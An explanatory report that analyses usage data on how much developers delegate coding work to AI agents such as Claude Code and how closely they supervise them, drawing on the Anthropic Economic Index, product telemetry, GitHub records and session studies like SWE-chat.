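# How much developers delegate to coding agents and how much they supervise them: the usage data

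## What can be counted when a developer uses a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task by using tools in a loop. It reads files, edits code, runs commands, reads the results and continues until it finishes or something stops it. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Older programming assistants mostly suggested the next few lines for a programmer to accept or ignore. An agent can turn a one-sentence request into finished changes across a dozen files, so the developer has to decide how much to delegate and how closely to supervise.

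The companies that sell coding agents publish most of the data on how much developers delegate to the agents and how much they supervise them, drawing on conversations and product logs. Academic researchers count the traces that agents leave on GitHub, and developers describe their own habits in surveys. All of these data are relevant to whether human involvement in programming is shrinking, but each source covers only some of the steps between a request and code in a working product, and a person can intervene at many points in that process.

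### One bug, from request to merge

Suppose a bug in an online shop gives customers a discount twice if they enter the code twice. A developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The request may be a single line or a page that names the file, the likely cause and the test the fix must pass. The page takes more human work and leaves the agent fewer decisions, but either request counts as one message.

The developer can ask for a plan before any code changes. According to Anthropic, the agent in Claude Code's plan mode explores the code and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source until the developer approves. The developer can send the plan back, rewrite parts of it or accept it. A developer who accepts it also chooses whether to check every edit by hand or let the agent run. Later approvals can matter much less if the developer has already settled a major question at this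 stage, such as whether a fix belongs in the pricing code or on the checkout page.

Then the agent starts to make tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or running a command. A bug like this might take thirty of them. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops for permission before most edits, commands and network requests. Auto-approve means any setting that lets the agent act without asking the user to confirm each action. One such setting in Claude Code lets file edits through for the developer to review afterwards. Another turns off nearly all checks. In a third, auto mode, a separate AI model called the classifier reviews riskier actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request, but ordinary edits inside the project folder skip this review. In auto mode, the new discount code may therefore be complete before either the developer or the classifier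 looks at it.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026, and newer versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan (Anthropic, 2026). Most developers previously had to turn auto mode on to stop approving actions themselves, but now they have to turn it off if they want to approve them. A count of auto-approved sessions that spans that date therefore reflects both developers' choices and Anthropic's change to the default.

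While the agent works, the developer can interrupt it, for example because it has begun to rewrite the whole discount module. The agent can also stop to ask a question, such as whether a second discount code should replace the first or be refused. The developer's answer decides how the product behaves, and it may well matter more than approving any single command. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for such questions.

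A turn is the agent's work between a human message and the agent's next stop, and a session is a series of turns in one conversation. Studies time turns differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures a turn from when Claude starts working to when it stops, whether because it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. A long turn therefore shows that the agent kept working without stopping, but not whether the developer was watching.

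When the agent has finished, the developer can read the changes, usually as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. The changes then normally go into a pull request, a proposal that other people can review before the changes join the project's main code. GitHub records each review as a general comment, an approval, or a request for changes. Reviewers can also comment on specific lines.

A cloud agent runs on a remote machine instead of working beside the developer, and returns a result, usually a pull request. With Copilot's cloud agent, the developer can ask for corrections in a pull-request comment, and GitHub shows the restart as an event in the public timeline. If a project requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task, so another reviewer has to approve. By default, a person must also approve runs of the project's automated workflows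 on Copilot's code. These workflows are scripts that build and test the code, and they may hold passwords or access rights. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that administrators can now waive this step.

The last step is the merge, which puts the fix into the main code. A person can merge it manually, or the project can have a rule that merges it automatically once certain conditions are met.

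Headless use removes much of the middle of this path. Anthropic defines it as running Claude Code from command-line scripts and automation tools with no interactive interface. The shop might run a nightly script that has the agent run the tests and fix whatever fails. Nobody is at the keyboard, so whoever wrote the script has to set permissions in advance, and Claude Code denies anything that would still need a person's answer. Anthropic notes that a setting can also remove the agent's tool for asking questions in unattended runs. Such a run shows no interruptions or live approvals because of how it is set up, but someone may still read every line of the resulting pull request in the morning.

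### Which records cover which steps

The work itself produces conversation transcripts, product telemetry and GitHub records. Researchers label the transcripts using a conversation classifier, a language model that identifies, for instance, whether the user handed over a whole task. This is different from the classifier that screens actions in auto mode. Product telemetry is the tool's log of its own use. GitHub records what happened to each pull request.

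| Where a person can act | Conversation classifier | Product telemetry | GitHub records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | Full text | Time and length of the prompt | Only a request made on GitHub |
| Approving a plan | If the transcript includes it | Yes, as a change of mode | No |
| Approving each action | If the transcript includes it | Yes, with the source of the decision | No |
| Interrupting | If the transcript includes it | Yes, if the product logs it | No |
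| Answering the agent's question | Yes | Partly | Only an exchange in the pull request |
| Reading the changes | Only if the developer then writes about them | Very little | No |
| Reviewing the pull request | No | No | Decision, comments and times |
| Merging | Only if the agent does it | Only if the agent does it | Yes |

Telemetry is the most detailed of the three and the easiest to misread. Anthropic documents the log that a company can collect from its own developers' use of Claude Code. The log records the result and source of each permission decision, so an analyst can tell whether a developer pressed "Yes" or a setting allowed the action. But the same source value covers automatic decisions that result from a company policy, a personal rule, the current mode, or a tool that is always treated as safe. For example, the developer might let the agent run the shop's tests and tick "don't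 ask again". If the agent then runs them twenty times in all, an interactive session logs one human decision and nineteen automatic ones, even though the developer's decision covered all twenty runs.

Claude Code's log records an event for each submitted prompt, including turns that Claude Code starts on its own, so a raw count of prompts can exceed the number of human messages. The log can also record how long the agent waited for permission, but the developer might have spent a ten-minute wait reading carefully or taking a phone call. A separate measure of active time excludes idle time and separates keyboard activity from the agent's processing. None of these measures covers the work of a reviewer who studies the diff in a browser.

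Human supervision may also not appear in transcripts. Many companies build products on Anthropic's models through its API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. Anthropic warns that an agent that seems to act alone in that traffic may have a human reviewing its work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

GitHub records what happens to the code after the point where transcripts usually end. Researchers identify agent pull requests, meaning those that a study attributes to a coding agent, by looking for an attribution mark: a bot account, a typical branch name, a line that names the agent as co-author, or a configuration file. If a developer commits the agent's fix under her own name and leaves no such mark, it looks like human work. Researchers also need to check who reviewed a pull request, because GitHub (2026) has extended Copilot's automatic code review to pull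 requests written by bots, including its own cloud agent. A pull request can therefore have a review even though no person has looked at it.

Surveys and interviews can cover every row of the table, including the reading that no log records. A developer can say that she spent most of an afternoon reading a diff, and why. Her figure is usually an estimate from memory, though, because few people time themselves.

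### Delegation and supervision

Much of the confusion over these figures comes from treating delegation and supervision as one quantity, when a developer can increase either without reducing the other. Delegation is how much work the developer hands over, which includes both the size of the task and how many of its decisions the agent makes. Supervision is how much of that work a person checks, and whether they do so before the agent starts, while it runs or after it finishes.

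*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI and university researchers, measures delegated workflows rather than conversations. It uses automated classifiers to estimate how long an experienced person would need for a requested task, and it tracks how long agents run and how many run at once. These figures measure how much work developers delegate. The paper discusses supervision and verification as further demands that delegation creates, but an agent's running time doesn't show whether anyone read the result.

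The discount bug can look almost unsupervised or heavily supervised, depending on what is counted. Suppose the developer writes one request in two minutes and leaves auto mode on. The agent makes thirty tool calls in twelve minutes, without an interruption or a question, and opens a pull request. A colleague then spends forty minutes reading the change line by line and trying several discount codes on a test copy of the shop before approving it. A conversation classifier would label this as a whole task handed over in one message, and telemetry would show one prompt and no action approved by a person. By both measures the developer delegated almost everything and supervised almost nothing, although people spent forty-two minutes on a fix that took the agent twelve, and forty of those minutes went to checking it.

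GitHub's record would not show how closely the colleague reviewed the pull request either. It would contain one pull request and one approval, and it could contain the same if the colleague had only glanced at the title before approving.

A developer can work in Manual mode, press "Yes" thirty times without reading, and merge the fix unread. The telemetry would show thirty human approvals, though the developer hardly supervised the agent. So I would not treat a fall in approvals as a fall in oversight without knowing what replaced them, especially since experienced users seem to be moving from approving single actions to monitoring the agent's work.

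### Reading a change over time

Even a perfect measure of supervision would leave room for two mistakes about trends. The numbers that follow are invented.

Human time is all the minutes people spend on a task, from writing the request to merging the change. An agent can reduce human time per task while total human time rises. For example, a developer without an agent might fix one bug a day and spend 60 minutes on it. If each bug takes 30 minutes of human time with an agent, and the developer now fixes three a day, the daily total rises to 90 minutes.

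| | Tasks per day | Human minutes per task | Total human minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| After | 3 | 30 | 90 |

Total time is the number of tasks multiplied by the time per task, so if a developer does three times as many tasks, total time falls only if each takes less than a third as long as before. Whether human involvement has fallen therefore depends on which measure is used. Time per task shows how much attention each change receives, which matters to someone worried about careless code, while total time shows how much work is left for programmers. The number of tasks also depends on how developers divide their work, since splitting one feature into three requests triples the count without adding any work.

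The other mistake is to read a composition effect as a change in behaviour. A composition effect is a change in an average that comes only from a change in who or what is counted. Suppose veterans auto-approve 40% of their sessions and newcomers 20%. When each group accounts for half of all sessions, the average is 30%. If newcomers' share then grows to three quarters, the average drops to 25% (a quarter of 40 plus three quarters of 20), although nobody has become more cautious.

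The average can also hide a real change. If the auto-approval rate rises from 40% to 48% among veterans and from 20% to 24% among newcomers during the same influx, the average stays at 30% even though both groups auto-approve more often.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code's user base is growing fast and therefore changing, and that it cannot separate this from changes in the tasks, the product or how long users let the agent work. Reporting new and experienced users separately helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who dislike giving an agent much autonomy may quit after a few sessions. Those who remain after several hundred sessions would then look more permissive than beginners even if none of them had changed a setting. To show that experience changes behaviour, a study has to follow the same people from early sessions to later ones.

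## The Anthropic Economic Index: delegated and collaborative coding conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports in which Anthropic estimates what people use its Claude models for and how users and Claude divide the work. The first edition drew on conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. The latest came out in June 2026, when Anthropic also last updated the Index's online dashboard. The reports sort conversations into automation, where Claude carries out a task for the user, and augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together.

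The Index lacks the data to show that developers are withdrawing from programming as automation rises. That would require figures on coding alone, collected in the same way at several dates. The Index has detailed coding figures for one week in April 2025, and a longer series that mixes coding with coursework, recipes and business email. Readers still often take a rise in automation to mean that people are withdrawing from the work. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, for example, described automation as increasingly common in the September 2025 edition, with more users trusting Claude to complete entire tasks.

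### How a conversation gets its label

Anthropic starts from a sample. Its September 2025, January 2026 and March 2026 editions each used a million conversations from one week on Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million records of API traffic. A Claude model reads each transcript and assigns it to one of five types, or to none if nothing fits. To protect users' privacy, the researchers work with the totals and not with the transcripts. Here are the five types, applied to the online shop whose discount codes work twice:

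| Type | Group | Coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The developer asks for a fix and a test, and sends little or nothing further |
| Feedback loop | Automation | The developer asks for a fix, runs it, pastes the error message back, and repeats this until the error is gone |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The developer and Claude rework the checkout code together, changing the design as they go |
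| Learning | Augmentation | The developer asks why the code applies the discount twice |
| Validation | Augmentation | The developer writes the fix herself and asks Claude to check it |

The model assigns each conversation one label, even if a developer hands over a fix, asks how it works and then has Claude check a second fix that she wrote herself. The samples also consist of conversations rather than people, so a developer who starts fifty conversations a week can count as much as fifty developers who start one each.

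The distinction between feedback loop and task iteration matters most, because it also separates automation from augmentation. Anthropic has not drawn it consistently. In its study of coding, Anthropic (2025) defined a feedback loop as a task completed with "environmental feedback", such as the errors a program produces when it runs. Anthropic's June 2026 report instead gives the example of a user who has Claude edit an email and then asks for a more casual tone. But in the January edition, Anthropic (2026) listed "edit", "rewrite" and "revise" among the words most typical of task iteration. An exchange about revising an email or tidying a function could plausibly count as either type.

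### One week of coding in April 2025

The coding study covers 500,000 interactions from April 6 to 13, 2025, on Claude.ai and Claude Code, which was then new. Anthropic gave the two products equal weight. It classed 79% of the Claude Code conversations as automation and 21% as augmentation. It classed 49% of the coding conversations on Claude.ai as automation.

Both kinds of automation were more common on Claude Code than on Claude.ai. Directive conversations made up 43.8% against 27.5%, and feedback loops, in which the developer kept coming back with results, made up 35.8% against 21.3%. Feedback loops therefore accounted for nearly half of the extra automation on Claude Code. If only directive conversations count as handing over a whole task, developers did so in 44% of Claude Code conversations and stayed involved in the other 56%, even though 79% were classed as automation.

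Anthropic itself noted that a feedback loop still needs a person, even if only to paste error messages, and listed the unclear boundary between automation and augmentation as a limitation of the study. It also expected more capable agents to need progressively less human input.

In an appendix to the study, Anthropic compared software conversations on Claude.ai with all others. The software conversations were more automated overall, but they were 11.2 points less likely to be directive and 18.3 points more likely to be feedback loops. Together with the coding figures above, these differences imply that about 39% of the other conversations were directive and only about 3% were feedback loops. So people using the chat service handed over a whole task less often when the task was coding. The automation total was higher for coding only because so many of its conversations were feedback loops,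 in which someone passed results back.

The study is limited as evidence about professional programming. It left out Claude.ai's Team and Enterprise plans, and Anthropic warned that its users were probably early adopters. It covered what developers delegated but not what they did with the code afterwards. Because it compared two products in the same week, it also cannot show what happens when a developer switches from one to the other. Developers may well open Claude Code for the tasks they already want to hand over.

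### The series for all kinds of use

The figures people usually cite as a trend cover Claude.ai as a whole. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the share of directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months, and that automation exceeded augmentation for the first time. By November 2025 the directive share had fallen to 32%, and augmentation was again in the majority. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation had risen slightly again on Claude.ai and that automation had dropped sharply in the API data.

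| Data from | Use | Product | Directive | Feedback loop | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coding | Claude Code | 43.8% | 35.8% | 79% | 21% |
| April 2025 | Coding | Claude.ai | 27.5% | 21.3% | 49% | 51%* |
| January 2025 | All | Claude.ai | 27% | 14%* | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | All | Claude.ai | 39% | 10%* | 49% | 47%* |
| November 2025 | All | Claude.ai | 32% | 13%* | 45% | 52% |
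| February 2026 | All | Claude.ai | – | – | – | Slightly above 52% |
| August 2025 | All | API | – | – | 77% | 12% |
| November 2025 | All | API | 64% | 11%* | About 75% | – |
| February 2026 | All | API | – | – | Sharply lower | Slightly higher |

Starred figures are calculated from the published ones by subtraction. A dash means the report's main text gives no figure. The main text of the June 2026 edition gives no new total for either group.

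The automation figures of 79%, 77% and about 75% in this table do not show a decline over seven months of 2025, because the first covers whole coding conversations on Claude Code, while the other two cover single exchanges from all sorts of software that uses the API. The 27.5% for April and the 39% for August are not comparable either, since the April figure covers only coding and the August figure covers everything.

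In the Claude.ai series, the rise in automation to August may partly reflect a change in the model used to label conversations. Appel and colleagues labelled the August conversations with two models. Claude Sonnet 4 classed 49% of them as automation, while the older Sonnet 3.7 classed 45% that way. Using the older model's figure halves the increase since January, although the directive share still rose significantly. Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 for the November data, and automation fell by four points, the same as the gap between the two August figures. Anthropic describes the effects of changing models as modest, but they are similar in size to the changes in the series.

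Appel and colleagues suggested that directive use might have risen because better models got more tasks right at the first attempt, or because users had learned from experience that they could hand over more. The March edition gives some reason to doubt the second explanation. It found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than other users to be directive, and more likely to iterate with Claude. However, the comparison covers all uses, not just coding, and leaves out everyone who had stopped using Claude, so it cannot show that practice makes people collaborate more.

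The mix of coding tasks also changed. Between the first edition and August 2025, the creation of new code grew from 4.1% to 8.6% of Claude.ai use, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. A request for a new program can fit in one message, whereas debugging tends to produce errors for the user to pass back, so some of the increase in directive conversations may come from developers asking for different things. Appel and colleagues ruled out a change in task mix as the cause because directive use had risen across a wide range of occupational categories. But new programs and bug fixes fall within the same broad category, so this check cannot rule out a change in the mix of coding tasks. The researchers suggested that the shift towards new code might mean models had become more reliable and left users less to fix, which could also be true.

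The drop between August and November was similarly broad. Anthropic suggested that new features, including file creation and persistent memory, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It concluded that the underlying trend was still towards automation, because November's 45% was above January's 41%. Three dated totals are weak evidence of a trend in either direction, especially since the classifier changed at least twice and the user base was growing. Between November and February 2026, the mix of uses shifted again, with coursework falling from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rising from 35% to 42%.

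### From "more directive" to "less human involvement"

Even a real rise in directive coding conversations would not show that developers put less work into the code, because the label describes only the exchange with the model. The discount fix would count as directive whether or not anyone had specified it carefully beforehand or reviewed it afterwards.

Agents also change what the directive label means. On a chat service, the developer has to run the code and paste the errors back, which makes the conversation a feedback loop. A coding agent can run the tests, read the errors and try again by itself, so the same job needs only one message and looks directive. The developer may have been spared only some copying and pasting. But if she used to read each error before passing it on, and sometimes noticed that the whole approach was wrong, she has lost a real chance to intervene. The automation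 total would not change in either case, because it includes both types of conversation.

A directive request may leave Claude little to decide. When Anthropic introduced a separate score for AI autonomy in the January edition, its example was a request to translate a paragraph into French. The user hands over the entire task, but it requires little judgment. Renaming a variable throughout a codebase is similar. But a developer who spends an hour going back and forth with an agent over the design of a payment system might leave it far more consequential choices.

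The June edition contains evidence that the model's work and the user's can grow together. Anthropic grouped work-related conversations in chat and in Cowork, its agent for tasks beyond coding, by the typical wage of the occupation each task belongs to. In the best-paid third, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in the lowest-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. The comparison leaves out Claude Code and cannot show whether users were checking the output carefully.

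### Coding moves out of the chat data

Computing tasks, most of them coding, peaked at 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 and fell to 34% by November. According to Anthropic, coding is moving to the API, where Claude Code now accounts for a large share of the sampled traffic. The size of the decline on Claude.ai is less certain than its direction. The March edition reports an 18% decline in computing tasks since August, but it also gives their February share as 35%, only slightly below August's 37%.

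Some of the most automated users may have left Claude.ai for Claude Code, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this alone explains little of the fall in automation on Claude.ai, unless there was a good deal of turnover among the remaining coders. Between August and November, computing tasks fell from about 37% to 34% of conversations. If the April differences between software and other conversations still held, losing that much typical coding would have lowered the automation share by about 0.2 percentage points and raised the directive share by about 0.3. The two shares actually fell by 4 and 7 points, respectively. Even if every lost coding conversation had been directive, the directive share would have dropped by only about 3 points.

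The more important effect of the move is that the Claude.ai data no longer covers developers who leave the chat service to work mainly with an agent, and they are the ones whose supervision is in question.

The API sample includes some of this work, but only as separate pieces. Each record is one prompt and one response, and Anthropic has no data linking it to earlier exchanges. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small calls, which the Index labels as distinct tasks. If the agent takes thirty steps to fix the discount bug, the job can produce dozens of records, most of them with no new message from the developer. A record from the middle of the job cannot show that she wrote a careful plan at the start or rejected the result at the end. Long agent runs also produce far more records than short ones, so the API percentages are not shares of sessions or developers.

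This may explain why automation in the API data fell sharply in the March edition just as coding was moving into what Anthropic calls more automated workflows. Augmentation rose only slightly, so if the shares still add up to 100%, most of the lost share must have gone to records that fit none of the five types. Those records already made up 11% in August 2025. A call in which the agent reads a file could easily be one of them, because the five types describe how a person and a model work together and the record has no person in it. On this reading, the fall comes from how the Index divides up agent sessions and isn't evidence that developers are taking back control.

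The June edition offers a better comparison of agents with chat. Anthropic had a model rate how far each conversation left decisions to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than chat and Cowork, and 0.53 points more when the output was a script or a piece of code. About two thirds of the 0.37-point gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code for the same kinds of task, and the rest because they used it for different kinds of output. Among conversations that used Claude Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points, so Claude Code's heavier use of the strongest models does not fully explain it.

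These ratings are the Index's best evidence that people delegate more when they work through an agent. In the most striking example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. But people choose which product to use, and someone who wants to discuss every paragraph of a post is unlikely to open a coding tool, so the difference may partly reflect that choice. The ratings also come from a single period, so they can't show whether delegation has changed over time.

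No edition has a coding-only series measured the same way over time. Only the April 2025 study compared coding on Claude.ai and Claude Code using the five types, and Anthropic has not published a matching update. The January 2026 edition charts directive, task iteration and learning conversations on Claude.ai by occupational group, but the chart omits feedback loops, and the classifier had changed since August. The June edition changed the method again by sampling continuously and grouping chat with Cowork. Anthropic also releases data that break the types down by task, so an outside researcher could assemble an approximate series for computing tasks on Claude.ai. That series would span several changes of classifier and miss the work that moved to Claude Code.

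The Index therefore cannot show the trend people often cite it for. To measure that trend, Anthropic would have to repeat the April 2025 study on whole Claude Code sessions, label the old and new samples with the same model, and report directive conversations and feedback loops separately. Anthropic's separate June 2026 study of Claude Code does classify whole interactive sessions and uses them to estimate how users and the agent share the decisions.

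## Who makes the decisions in a coding session

A developer can let an agent write every line of a fix and still decide what the fix should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates who made each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of decisions about what to do but only 20% of decisions about how to do it.

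The sample covers interactive sessions in the command line, on Claude.ai and in the Claude Code desktop app. In 56% of sessions, people were writing, fixing or testing code, or orchestrating other agents. The rest involved running software (17%), planning or exploring (14%), and data analysis or prose (13%), so the averages include work other than programming.

### How a model divides the decisions

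A Claude model reads the transcript of a session, lists every meaningful decision in it, and sorts the decisions into planning and execution. Planning covers what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution covers which files to change, what code to write, in which language, and which commands to run. The model then credits each decision to the user or to Claude, and the user's share is calculated separately for planning and execution in each session.

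For the online shop whose discount codes work twice, an invented list might look like this:

| Decision | Kind | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the double discount | Planning | Developer |
| Show an error when a customer repeats a code | Planning | Developer |
| Call the job done when a new test passes | Planning | Developer |
| Put the check in the pricing code, not on the checkout page | Planning | Claude |
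| Which file to change | Execution | Claude |
| How to compare two codes | Execution | Claude |
| How to word the error message | Execution | Claude |
| Where to put the test | Execution | Claude |
| Run only the pricing tests | Execution | Developer |

The developer made three of the four planning decisions (75%) and one of the five execution decisions (20%), which is close to Anthropic's averages.

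Every decision counts equally, regardless of its importance. If Claude makes the comparison of codes case-sensitive, a customer can enter SAVE10 and then save10 and still get the discount twice. That execution decision determines whether the fix works, but it counts the same as the wording of the error message. The shares also depend on how finely the model divides the work. If it listed the file, the function and the line as three decisions instead of one, the developer's share of execution decisions would drop from 20% to 14%, even though the session was the same.

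Anthropic's description of the method doesn't specify whether a plan that Claude proposes and the user accepts counts as the user's decision or Claude's. The 70% could therefore include plans that users approved without much thought, or leave out plans that they weighed carefully before agreeing.

The 70% is also an average over sessions. A session with two planning decisions counts as much as one with forty, so users may have made more or less than 70% of all the planning decisions in the sample.

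### How reliable the shares are

Anthropic reports that the classifiers' labels correlate with telemetry in the expected directions and match those of a strong reference model on the majority of sessions. In the most specific check in the main text, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. That supports the labels for the kind of work, but telemetry can't be used to confirm who chose an approach. "The majority" could mean little more than half of sessions, and two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as the correct answers.

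In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, Anthropic also warns outside researchers who use its transcript-reading tool that the results of this kind of analysis are sensitive to how a question is worded, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that a model that has to judge every conversation will do so even when it has little evidence. For example, a session that opens with "fix the failing tests" and ends four minutes later shows little about who chose the approach, but a classifier that must name either the user or Claude will still name one.

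One of those outside groups, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, while Claude assisted. This figure counts chat conversations instead of decisions in coding sessions, so it doesn't confirm the similar 70% figure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a study closer to Anthropic's own, on about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. It had not finished its analysis when Anthropic described the project, and its early results are about how much time the agent saves.

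The June study leaves out non-interactive use, including headless use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. It also leaves out sessions in other companies' code editors and in software built with Anthropic's development kits. Its averages therefore describe Claude Code sessions in which a person is present to make decisions. If developers move routine jobs into scripts, the remaining interactive sessions will tend to be the ones that need discussion. Users' share of the decisions in those sessions could then hold steady or rise while people take part in fewer decisions overall.

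The averages also don't show whether the division of labour changed over time, because the main text gives only one pair of figures for all seven months. Any change in the averages could also be partly due to a change in the mix of work. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, operating software grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together doubled from about 10% to 20%.

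Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose by 27% over the period. It rose by 43% for building software and by 32% for fixing it, so the shift between kinds of work does not explain all of the growth. Users seem to have delegated larger or harder jobs over time. But the estimates are rough, and they do not show whether users made fewer of the decisions.

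### Work per instruction

Anthropic's other measure is how much Claude does after each prompt, regardless of who made the decisions. A typical session has about four turns. Claude takes around ten actions per prompt on average and produces about 2,400 words of output per turn. About 2% of sessions average more than 100 actions per prompt, and about one in 2,300 averages more than 500.

Claude takes about eight actions per prompt when the user makes over 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude makes over 80% of the planning decisions. So Claude tends to do more between messages when the user decides less. But Anthropic also found longer runs among the users who seem to know most about the task:

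| User's apparent expertise | Actions per prompt | Words of output per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | About 5 | About 600 |
| Expert | About 12 | About 3,200 |

Claude can thus take many actions after a loose request that leaves the planning to it, or after a detailed request from someone who has already done the planning. The number of actions per prompt is therefore a poor measure of how much control a person has given up.

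The link between expertise and output may come partly from how Anthropic defines expertise. Claude rates each user on a five-point scale for the task at hand, so a senior engineer who asks her first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. The rating is based on how precisely the user frames directions, what she asks Claude to verify, and whether she corrects Claude more often than Claude corrects her. But precise directions probably also give Claude more to do. A developer who lists six changes in one message looks like an expert and sets off a long run, while a developer who sends the same changes one at a time gets less work per prompt.

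Differences in the work also explain some of the gap. When Anthropic held constant the kind of work, the task's estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output, compared with 140% and over 400% from the unadjusted figures in the table. The adjustment can't remove the overlap between precise directions and long runs.

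The same problem affects the study's result on success. Sessions with users rated as novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A session counts as verified only if there is hard evidence, such as a passing test, a commit (a saved set of code changes) or the user's explicit confirmation. Asking Claude to run the tests can therefore both raise a user's expertise rating and produce the evidence of success.

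Novices also gave up more often when a session ran into errors or other trouble. They abandoned 19% of those sessions without any code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic takes this as a sign that expertise is valuable partly because it helps people steer the agent when something goes wrong. If that is right, experts' long agent runs depend on their ability to step in, even when they rarely do.

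### Corrections and rejections in public sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected coding-agent sessions from public projects on GitHub. Outsiders can read these sessions, unlike the ones behind Anthropic's figures. The developers had installed a tool from Entire.io that logs agent sessions and links them to commits. By September 2026, the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users and 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

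Entire's tool tracks which committed lines came from the agent and which from a person, so these figures do not depend on a model's reading of the transcript. Agents wrote 55.3% of committed lines on average, but few sessions were near that average. Baumann and colleagues use "vibe coding" for sessions in which the agent wrote practically all of the committed code:

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Agent's lines that reached the commit | Possible vulnerabilities added per 1,000 lines |
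|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person | 25.0% | – | 0.12 |
| Both | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| The agent, at least 99% (vibe coding) | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

In the sessions where people wrote all the code themselves, they used the agent to explain code, track down bugs or handle version control. When the agent did write code, 59% of its lines reached a commit, and people deleted about 30%. People kept more of the agent's code in vibe coding sessions, either because it was better or because they examined it less closely. The higher rate of possible security flaws in those sessions fits the second explanation, although the rate may also be higher because agents write different kinds of code from people.

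Users still pushed back after about 46% of prompts in Claude Code sessions, or 50% if interruptions are counted. Pushback means that the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that the result was broken. Corrections include changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", so not every case is a complaint about the agent's work. Users pushed back about as often in vibe coding sessions as in others, so developers who let the agent write all the code may still be checking what it does, at least closely enough to object.

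These labels come from a small language model, which Baumann and colleagues tested on 100 prompts that people had also labelled. The model's labels for whether a prompt was pushback matched theirs 79% of the time, while two people labelling separately matched each other 94% of the time. If the model mislabels 21% of all prompts and every error goes the same way, the true pushback rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The real error is probably smaller, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

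SWE-chat also reports changes over time, which the June study's main text does not. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, while the rates of pushback and interruption stayed fairly stable from January to September. Taken at face value, these figures mean that developers delegated more of the code writing but objected about as often. This is the clearest sign in these session studies that delegation can grow without a matching fall in supervision.

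However, the developers in the data changed a lot between the April and September releases. The collection grew from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The rise in vibe coding may therefore also come partly from this change in the sample. Entire's own repository still supplies about 16% of all sessions. Developers also have to opt in, and if they abandon an agent's work completely, the session never reaches the public record, so the collection misses some of the most decisive rejections.

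The transcripts offer some support for Anthropic's division between planning and execution. When Claude Code finishes a plan, it makes a tool call to leave plan mode and start the work. These calls were 0.1% of all tool calls, but they were the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Users often stepped in just as planning ended, before the agent had changed any code.

Developers also intervened in execution. Baumann and colleagues had a model sort users by their behaviour in each session, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects how the agent carries it out. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that Claude makes 80% of the execution decisions, because a developer who overrules one decision in twenty makes only 5% of them but may have reviewed all twenty.

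Researchers could test the decision classifier on these public transcripts by comparing its labels with labels from people who have read the same sessions. They could also use sessions from outside SWE-chat. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier release of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions that developers saved using SpecStory, a tool that exports their chats with coding agents.

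### Experience and acceptance in Cursor

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of Cursor users without using a model to estimate their expertise. Sarkar measured how often they sent requests to the editor's agent and how often they accepted its edits. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) summarises the results for Cursor, the company that sells the editor.

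More experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often. For each additional standard deviation of experience, the acceptance rate rose by about 6% of its average, so an average of 50%, for example, would rise to 53%. With Tab, Cursor's autocomplete feature, junior developers were more likely than experienced ones to accept suggestions.

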